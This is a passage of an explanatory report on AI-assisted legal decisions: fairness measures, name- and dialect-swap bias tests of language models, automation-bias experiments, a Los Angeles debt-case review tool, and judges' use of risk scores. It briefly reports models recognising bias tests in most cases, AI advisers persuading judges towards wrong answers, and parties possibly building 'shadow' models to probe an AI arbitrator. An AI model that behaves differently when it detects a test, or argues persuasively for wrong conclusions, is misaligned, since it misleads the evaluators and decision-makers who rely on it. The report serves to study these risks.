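Suppose instead that claims with a signed delivery note win 60% of the time and claims without one win 30%, whoever brings them. If 100 of the 300 second-language claimants have a note, the group wins 120 claims, or 40%. If 200 of the 300 native speakers have one, that group wins 150, or 50%. The gap is the same as before, yet the platform treats equal evidence equally. The institution should therefore compare claims with a note separately from claims without one. But if second-language claimants had notes and failed to upload them because the platform gave its instructions only in complicated English, this comparison would hide the unfairness.

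The choice of fairness measure also matters, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Demographic parity requires equal success rates for all groups, which a system could achieve by awarding money to people with bad claims. Equality of opportunity requires equal success rates among people who qualify, here those with good claims. That is closer to what a court is supposed to deliver, but someone has to know which claims are good. Researchers studying parole can look up who reoffended, but contract disputes have no comparable record of who should have won. The institution would have to pay arbitrators to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first result, and they might share the system's bias.

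The institution also needs to know which group each party belongs to. Most files don't record this, and collecting it creates another set of sensitive data to protect.

### Changing one detail and rerunning the case

Another test avoids the problem of unlike cases by using the same case twice. The tester runs a file, changes only a name or another detail that the law treats as irrelevant, and runs it again in a fresh session. AI output can vary even when the input doesn't, so each version needs several runs. Otherwise the tester might mistake randomness for bias. The name test that Worledge and colleagues ran in Los Angeles was of this kind, and its result was reassuring.

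*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant details change the sentences that language models give. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They gave the resulting 177,100 versions to 16 models for sentencing. On average, more than 15% of the cases received a different sentence after a change.

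Some of that was randomness, so the researchers also looked for changes that consistently made sentences harsher or lighter. They tested 96 values per model, of which about five should look significant by chance at the 5% threshold. In the main test, 14 of 15 models had more significant values than chance could plausibly explain. When the defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient to women, and when household registration did, they tended to sentence people from rural areas more harshly. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions.

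The study covers criminal sentencing, mostly by small and mid-sized models that are now old. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court would have used them. The study shows that the method can find bias in legal files, but not how much bias a current commercial tool has in contract cases.

Newer models can pass such a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five of them job applications, credit files and medical emergencies that differed only in the name. None of 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. The review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that earlier name tests found disadvantages for some groups in hiring and advice. The models may have improved, but part of the disagreement comes from how researchers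 set up the tests.

When Vohra and Ravikiran put the same file under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equal every time. The models called the request a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases when asked an open question about its purpose. They also ranked the files equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties reveal little about race. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 models that had to divide $10,000 among people in need. Nearly all split the money equally when the demographic difference was obvious, but small disparities appeared when the comparison was disguised. A dispute tool normally sees one file at a time, so the test is less obvious, but the tester should still mix the altered files with ordinary ones.

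Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates gained about as much from being first on the list as from any demographic difference. In arbitration, the claimant's statement normally comes first, so a sample of cases would be worth rerunning with the two statements in reverse order.

A name is only one way a file can reveal who someone is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice, such as whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. When GPT-5.2 gave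 legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than white users with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

This weakens the reassurance from Los Angeles. A tool that ignores names may still be influenced by how a person writes, and in a documents-only case the arbitrator and the system have little besides the writing to assess. A better test would present the same facts in formal English, in dialect and with second-language mistakes. The tester would have to check that each version makes the same legal points, which is much more work than swapping a name.

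Even a good test of this kind covers only the system's draft. The human reviewer may add her own bias or remove the system's, and she can't decide the same case twice without her first decision influencing the second.

### The parole experiment

Reviewers might correct for a system's bias if they are told how biased it is. Daish and colleagues tested this with 48 Americans recruited online, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants, who did not need legal expertise, read profiles of people eligible for parole and decided whether to release each one. Each profile had a photograph, a name and a criminal record. The profiles came from real Florida data, which the researchers rebalanced so that every combination of race and sex had the same criminal histories and the same rate of reoffending.

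Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of these three conditions varied. The researchers used no actual AI. They made the recommendations right half the time and produced the charts with a random number generator.

Each participant's accuracy gap between Black and white candidates was counted as a positive number, whichever group came off worse. The average gap was 27 percentage points without help, 17 with AI recommendations and 11 with the charts as well. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24 to 17 to 11. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The charts had no significant effect on how often participants followed the AI, and participants found the system harder to use with the charts.

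The unequal number of decisions makes this result difficult to interpret. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates has a 25-point gap after one extra mistake in either group. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps shrink in nearly the same way, so the larger number of decisions could explain most or all of the improvement. The researchers say that they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would settle the question.

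Lay participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so ordinary people may often misread such a chart. We can't infer from these results what an experienced arbitrator would do when she has a full record, has to give reasons and knows that the losing side will read them.

Better participants also couldn't tell from a warning about bias which individual decisions were wrong. An arbitrator who learns that the delivery platform favours native speakers by ten points still doesn't know whether the claimant in front of her is one of the 30 who should have won. If she leans towards every second-language claimant, she will turn some correct decisions into wrong ones. The warning is more useful to the institution, which can withdraw the tool, correct it or have people decide the affected cases again.

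### What past awards pass on

A system trained on past awards learns to decide as past arbitrators did. If those arbitrators accepted excuses for late delivery more readily from companies with lawyers, a system that copies this habit will score better when tested against their awards. In their sentencing study, Hu and colleagues found that the models that came closer to the real sentences also tended to be more biased. An institution that checks its tool only against old awards could therefore mistake inherited bias for accuracy.

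Removing names and company details from the awards wouldn't solve this, because other facts can serve as proxies for them. The length of a statement or the way it cites cases may indicate whether a party had a lawyer. Omer Er, a New York lawyer who commented on the AI Arbitrator in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, also worries that a system trained on past awards will suppress legal arguments that were absent from them. This is a plausible opinion rather than a finding. A reviewer can partly guard against the risk by reading the parties' arguments before the draft.

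Parties that appear often may gain a further advantage. A builder with 50 cases on the same platform can compare 50 awards and learn which wording and exhibits tend to succeed, while the drywall firm sees only one. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two lawyers quoted in the same report, expect some parties to build "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator and test their arguments on them first. There is no published evidence yet that anyone has succeeded.

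To test whether frequent parties have learned to influence the system, the institution could have a lawyer rewrite a first-time party's statement in the frequent party's style, without adding any facts or arguments, and see whether the system's draft changes. Swapping only the parties' names wouldn't detect this influence, since the advantage would lie in the text. The institution could also compare the results of frequent and first-time parties, but a higher win rate for frequent parties wouldn't prove influence, because a large builder may settle its weak cases and arbitrate only the strong ones.

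## Why reviewers miss machine errors

In the drywall dispute, the email that the AI misread is in the record, and the arbitrator can open it in seconds. She may still miss the error, because people have less reason to check the record when they already have a finished draft. Psychologists measured this effect in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and researchers have since run similar tests with answers written by language models.

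### How a draft changes the way a person reads

An arbitrator who writes an award from scratch has to search the file for material. If an AI drafts the award first, she can complete it without searching the file, which makes automation bias possible.

The reviewer makes a commission error if she believes the draft's false statement that the builder approved the partition on 4 March and leaves the $5,500 in the award. If she also overlooks the builder's deduction for cracked panels because the draft never mentions it, that is an omission error. The omission is harder to catch because nothing in the draft alerts her to the deduction, whereas she can doubt the stated approval and trace it to an exhibit.

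A reviewer who opens the exhibit may still miss the error. She may see an email from the builder about a partition, with the right date, and move on without taking in what it says. Or she may read it properly, notice that it only asks for a price, and assume the system must have relied on something else in the file.

A draft also gives her a starting point, and people tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An arbitrator who spots the $2,000 subtraction error will cut the award from $31,500 to $29,500 and may feel she has done her job, although the builder owes at most $24,000. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, also makes her more likely to accept the draft's conclusions. Once she believes the builder approved the partition, a later email about site access may look like further proof.

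Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when most drafts are good. If 2% of a system's drafts contain a serious error, about two reviewers in three will meet none in their first twenty. Those reviewers then have reason to think that checking wastes time. If they check less, they are also less likely to notice the next error, so they may go on believing that the drafts are sound after one is not. A system may earn this trust even if it makes far more errors than an arbitral institution would accept. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites research in which people became less likely to question automation once they perceived it as reliable at least 70% of the time.

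### The flight simulator experiments

In the classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Its figures match those that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gave for the published paper.

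The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit, not pilots. Each used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in total across eight flights, each lasting just over eight minutes.

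Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate, so the students had the information they needed to catch a failure.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one aided student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

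The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but Skitka's report shows that the aided group did better overall:

| Type of event | Aided group, average correct | Unaided group, average correct |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
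| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The report doesn't give the unaided group's score on the six wrong-prompt events, but subtracting the group's other scores from its total leaves a score of about six. The aid raised the students' success rate by 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by 52 points when it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped improving their overall success rate once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that students treated a less reliable aid the same way. An AI drafting tool could likewise improve the average award while making its own mistakes harder to catch.

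The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them. This could mean that suspicion leads people to check, or that people who check find more faults.

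In this experiment, the aided students steered no more accurately than the others and found the work just as difficult. Supporters of AI drafting often expect it to free the arbitrator for the difficult parts of a case, but the experiment measured no such benefit from the aid.

### Warnings, second readers and accountability

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check and was also given a short lesson on omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

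Only the lesson made a measurable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 for those who were only ordered to check and 3.84 for those who knew they could check. The lesson had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. One likely reason is that seeing an instruction on the screen reminds trained people to check it, and they get no such reminder when the aid is silent.

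These results are discouraging for institutions that rely on a rule requiring arbitrators to verify AI output, or on a checkbox confirming that they have done so. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from either, but it suggests that institutions should explain to reviewers how errors get missed, with examples, as well as tell them to be careful.

The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Aviation Today's account of the research mentions social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. On a tribunal of three arbitrators, each might assume that one of the others has opened the exhibits. Skitka's pairs are an imperfect comparison, though, because the co-pilots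 also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that instructions meant to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The benefit appeared only when the researchers regrouped the pilots afterwards by how accountable each one said they felt.

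The pilot results don't show whether feeling accountable makes pilots check more, since conscientious pilots may do both without one causing the other. An arbitrator who already takes her responsibility for the award seriously will probably check the exhibits, but the results give little reason to think that a sentence about responsibility in the rules will change the habits of someone who doesn't.

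### Workload, confidence and teams of people and machines

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with a single task, and that a heavier mental load made it worse. An arbitrator with one file and a free afternoon is therefore still at risk, though less so than a Los Angeles research attorney with four minutes per case.

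People who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to the bias, according to PSQH, which cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues among other work. This favours experienced reviewers, at least where their confidence is justified. It also suggests a danger in giving arbitrators disputes outside their field. A construction arbitrator handling a dispute about software licences, for example, may trust the draft because she doubts her own judgment.

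Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI system together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision-making tasks and improved it on content-creation tasks. The overall loss didn't appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the average may be a poor guide to current systems.

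The meta-analysis also found that people who outperformed the AI did even better with its help, but when the AI was better, involving people typically made the result worse than the AI's own. An institution would therefore need to know how often its arbitrators and its system are each right on the same kind of dispute.

### Checking answers from a language model

A reviewer of legal text has to work out whether an argument is right, which is harder than reading gauges in a simulator. Recchia and colleagues studied a task closer to legal review. They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct, and asked them to choose between two possible answers to difficult questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language that few people know.

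In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions alone and then again after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and had no other sources to consult.

The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting all of the model's direct answers would have given them 75%. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) still answered it correctly. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, these rejections lowered accuracy by more than the corrections raised it.

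Even the 38% success rate overstates participants' skill. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had changed its mind during the conversation and supported the correct answer. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will stop working if a system is wrong but consistent, as a draft award can be. If the AI misreads the email of 4 March at the start, every later paragraph about the partition may agree with the misreading, and a reviewer will find the error only by checking the exhibit.

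Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. This second finding comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. In most disputes, the parties' own submissions already provide opposing arguments. The experiment offers some support for reading them before the draft, but not for having a machine write them. In a default case, where the defendant has said nothing, a court might still ask a system to write the defendant's side.

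The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and then aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI tools. The model was again right 75% of the time. For half of the participants, GPT-4 also listed points to research to help them check its answer.

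Participants without the list finished with 74% accuracy, and those who had it finished with 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together they spent about 1,700 hours on research, if everyone used the full 20 minutes, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. They must have corrected some of the model's mistakes, but they replaced about as many right answers with wrong ones.

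After doing research, participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. People understandably feel more certain once they have looked for evidence and found some that seems to fit. An arbitrator's sincere statement that she checked the draft and is satisfied with it is therefore weaker evidence of the draft's accuracy than an institution might assume.

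Paying for correct answers made little visible difference. The researchers paid the first 67 freelancers a fixed amount per question and offered the other 39 a $15 bonus for a correct answer. Those who worked without the list of research points averaged 74% under both schemes. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so this wasn't a clean test of the bonus. Freelancers with the list did slightly worse than those without it in the first batch, and there was no significant difference in the second.

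### Whether explanations help

A legal draft nearly always comes with reasons, but the evidence on whether reasons help a reviewer find mistakes depends on the kind of explanation. In their review of earlier experiments, Worledge and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues for two effects. Free-form explanations, in which the system describes its reasoning in ordinary prose, made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that let users check a recommendation against relevant evidence could reduce that reliance.

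The difference makes sense in the drywall case. "The builder's correspondence shows that it accepted the additional work" is a reason that sounds like the product of careful reading. A link that opens the email with the relevant sentence highlighted gives the arbitrator something she can test. She still has to open it, since a citation can also reassure someone who never does. Highlights can mark only material that the system found, so they should help more with commission errors than with omissions such as the cracked panels.

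A persuasive system can also argue well for the wrong side. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. A real drafting tool doesn't argue for the wrong side on purpose, but if newer models write more convincingly about everything, the errors that remain may become harder to notice even as they become rarer.

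Worledge and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a language model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it arrived at its answer. This matters a great deal to someone investigating the system for bias, but less to an arbitrator checking an award, who needs to know whether the exhibits and the law support the stated reasons.

### How far the findings apply to experts

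Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and none had an arbitrator's training or reputation to protect. The pilots in the cockpit research are the best test of whether professionals do much better, because they were working in their own field.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study, other researchers found that 75% of crews with an automatic system shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper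 checklists.

Both novices and professionals make commission errors. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots also make omission errors, but the comparison of 41% with 3% comes from undergraduates and shouldn't be applied to professionals. Skitka tested the benefit of a lesson about automation bias only on students, so that finding shouldn't be applied to professionals either. She mentions a related simulation in which pairs of pilots still showed the bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

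Compared with the students in the laboratory, an arbitrator has more time to catch an error but more work to do to find it. The students had ten seconds to react to a gauge, with one hand busy on the joystick, while an arbitrator has days and can reread a document. But the students could check the aid with a glance, whereas checking a draft award may take hours of reading. The temptation to skip a check presumably grows with the time it takes.

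Expertise should help most where the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who continued beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the participants' success may have come from giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. An arbitrator with 20 years in construction can likewise rely on her own knowledge when a draft misdescribes how builders usually approve extra work. But she won't know from experience that the system misread the date on an invoice, and her advantage in general knowledge will shrink as models improve.

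This research offers little evidence about lawyers in particular. In the freelancers' study, legal experience didn't significantly predict how well participants did, but the researchers recorded it only as a yes or no, and the questions also covered surgery and Lojban. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges in US criminal courts often override computer-generated risk scores. However, a risk score is one piece of advice that a judge can weigh against her own view of the defendant, whereas an arbitrator who reads a draft award before the file may not yet have a view of her own.

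## What AI recommendations do to legal decisions

People in laboratory studies accept many of a machine's mistakes, but judges in US criminal courts often disregard computer-generated risk scores. About two decades of court data on risk scores and a recent experiment using debt cases from Los Angeles help explain the difference.

### The audit of Los Angeles debt cases

Worledge and colleagues estimated, from the attorneys' hours and the number of requests, that a Los Angeles research attorney has an average of four minutes for each default case. For the audit of 188 granted judgments in cases filed in 2023 and 2024, three law students independently checked each case against written guidelines. Their majority view on each legal requirement became the benchmark.

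The 4% of cases that should have failed outright had problems such as a debt that was too old or a file that didn't show that the debt buyer owned the debt. In the 10% that called for a smaller award, the debt buyer had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. The 32% that needed correcting first had faults such as missing proof of the debtor's last known address. The researchers estimate that Los Angeles alone may produce more than a thousand wrong default judgments in debt cases each year.

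Some of these findings are open to argument because the student auditors sometimes disagreed. They agreed in 88% of cases on whether the documents proved the date of the last payment and showed that the claim was in time. But the court's record is hard to defend. About half of the sample came from requests for judgment, chosen regardless of the outcome. The court had rejected none of these for the reasons that the audit covered, though six had defects that should have barred judgment. Human review without AI was letting nearly everything through, so a tool wouldn't have to be very good to improve on it.

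### How the tool checks its quotations

The team's prototype, the Default Assistant, converts the scanned filings to text and stores them page by page. For each requirement, a search program retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that look most relevant, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 picks out the relevant quotes and tables. The software then searches the original filing for each passage, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with text copied directly from the filing. After this check, the model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the remaining passages.

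A model that writes its conclusion before identifying the evidence may attach a source that doesn't support that conclusion. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they identified the evidence before writing.

The check stops invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but not genuine ones that don't support the recommendation. It also doesn't help when the search misses the relevant page. The researchers say such search failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool.

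### Students alone, the tool alone and both together

For the trial, the researchers recruited 66 law students who hadn't reviewed debt cases before and gave them 80 minutes of training that a court research attorney had helped design. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool's recommendations, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. Each student had 12 cases to review, with up to 10 minutes for each. Both groups used the same files and on-screen checklist.

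Average accuracy on a requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the tool, and review time was 25.9% lower. Both differences are statistically significant. The time reduction was about 13 seconds per requirement, which implies that a case took roughly six minutes without the tool and a little over four with it. The results rest on 204 case reviews per group, about half of what 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

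The researchers also scored the tool's recommendations without any student:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 95% | 96% | 98% |
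| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students using the tool scored higher than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage wasn't statistically significant. They scored lower on the seventh, the consistency of the request with the complaint. Average scores across all seven were about 88% for students alone, 93% for the tool alone and 94% for students using the tool. The tool alone would therefore have delivered roughly four-fifths of the improvement. Still, the students did better than the British freelancers in the previous section, whose hours of research added nothing to GPT-4's answers.

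### Defects found and valid claims rejected

High accuracy is easy to reach when most filings are in order. No case in the trial had a defect in the sworn declaration or the proof of agreement. Someone who ticked "Satisfied" for every requirement without opening a file would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as the students with the tool and more often than those without it.

The number of defects found is more informative. The published rates imply that students alone found 67 of 89 defects, or 75%, and students with the tool found 75, or 84%. Six of the eight additional defects were requests that didn't match the complaint. Students with the tool found one fewer defect in debtors' addresses. Since more than one student reviewed some of the files, even the larger gain comes from only a few cases.

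False alarms fell much further, from about 144 to 76, so most of the gain in accuracy came from students no longer rejecting paperwork that met the requirements. That benefits the debt buyer, which avoids filing again, and the court, which avoids a second review. In this trial the tool did not mainly protect defendants, though someone told only that it made reviewers more accurate might assume it did.

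The balance could be different in the courthouse. Students working alone were far stricter than the court, which had approved every case in the audit. Worledge and colleagues suggest that this strictness left the tool less room to increase the number of defects found. The tool could increase that number more for attorneys who now approve almost everything, though the trial didn't test this.

The researchers also looked for overreliance. They counted the cases in which a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation and a student without it got the same requirement right. Such cases were few for any one requirement but occurred across the requirements. Students corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes.

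The students also replaced some of the tool's correct answers with wrong ones. Judging by the accuracy figures, the tool made roughly 100 errors over all the reviews, and the students using it finished with about 90. If they corrected more than half of the tool's errors, they must have introduced about 40 new ones by rejecting correct recommendations. The same group can therefore trust a tool too much on some questions and too little on others.

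### How far the trial resembles a court

When the 10 minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which complicates the comparison. Most requirements were actually satisfied, so this rule probably raised slow students' accuracy, but it probably also lowered the number of defects they found. Students without the tool were slower, so the rule may have affected them more.

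Court attorneys differ from the participants in experience, and it isn't obvious which way this would change the result. An attorney who has handled hundreds of these files may spot the tool's mistakes faster, but she may also need its help less. She would have an average of four minutes per case, and the court has no standard checklist like the one in the trial, which may have improved all the participants' work, with or without AI.

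Each student also used the tool in a single session, so the trial can't show whether reviewers check less carefully after seeing several hundred good recommendations, as one would expect. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

The researchers tested for bias by changing names across 155 cases, and the tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The tool answers narrow questions, such as whether a date appears in a sworn statement, which leaves less room for bias than assessing damages would. The researchers say addresses and spending patterns still need testing.

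Two earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite suggest that the form of AI help matters. In a 2024 study by Nielsen and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting reduced their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In another study published in 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students GPT-4 for drafting. The students worked much faster, and quality changed little or not at all. Courts have put much effort into summaries, but this evidence suggests that helping people find the relevant passage may be a better use of that effort.

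### Judges who receive risk scores

Field evidence on judges comes mainly from criminal cases. In many US courts, a judge who decides on bail or a sentence receives a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most scores are simple sums of points for factors such as age and past convictions, and they predate language models. They are useful here because courts have used them on real defendants for many years and researchers can later see what some of those defendants did.

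*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what the researchers believe is the first real-world randomised trial of such scores. They gave the judge a score and a recommendation about release in randomly selected cases and neither in the others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) presents a way to use this kind of data to compare a judge alone, a judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone.

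Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. That figure overstates the recommendation's influence, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. Neither the rate of overly lenient decisions nor the rate of overly harsh ones differed significantly between cases with and without the recommendation. The recommendations alone did worse than the judges because they called for cash bail unnecessarily often.

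An experiment may also change the behaviour it measures. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to a score as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases receive scores. A judge who sees scores in only some of her cases might treat them differently from a judge who sees them every day.

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts across the state used a points system to identify those least likely to reoffend. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just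 below the cutoff with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

So the judges did pay attention to it, but they followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of the cases that had one. They also seem to have become harsher towards defendants without the tick, so the overall rate of imprisonment didn't change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

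The tool's influence then faded. In the early years, 45–50% of defendants with a recommendation received an alternative punishment, compared with 35–40% in the later years up to 2017. The gap in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish it from zero. They suggest that the novelty and initial training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. They quote a Virginia judge from an earlier study who said of the risk scores, "I also don't go to psychics."

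Research on automation bias would suggest the opposite, that people check a system less as they come to trust it. But a Virginia judge had little chance to learn that the scores were right. If she jailed someone with a low score, she would never find out whether he would have stayed out of trouble. The worksheets also ranked defendants without giving the probability that any of them would reoffend. Judges in Pennsylvania likewise ignored a sentencing tool because they found it unhelpful, as a researcher who interviewed them explained for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. After years of public criticism, the state had stopped showing judges the scores themselves.

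Most Virginia sentences follow guilty pleas, often with an agreement between prosecution and defence, so prosecutors share responsibility for many of these decisions. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests a modest effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review of 22 observational studies, in which Viljoen and colleagues found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

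### Whether overrides improved decisions

An override is useful if the judge has information that the tool lacks. To test this in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model from more detailed criminal records. If judges had been correcting the official score, their overrides should have tended to match the new model's predictions, but they didn't.

Age explained much more. Judges were 6–7 percentage points more likely to spare a defendant under 23 from jail or prison than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The tool added 13 points for being under 30, more than the nine it added for five or more past periods in prison or jail. Young people do reoffend more, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. The judges were probably pursuing an aim other than predicting reoffending, though their overrides look like mistakes when treated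 as predictions.

The published version of the research, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), simulates what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young defendants would have received harsher sentences. Whether the overrides improved sentencing therefore depends on how much weight one gives to each result. The 2019 version also reports a racial disparity that is harder to defend. Among defendants who were not recommended for an alternative punishment, judges were about three percentage points less likely to grant one to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

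Bail decisions allow a cleaner test of accuracy, because the law limits judges to considering the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each judge, it compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. This required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could base the estimate on similar defendants released by more lenient judges.

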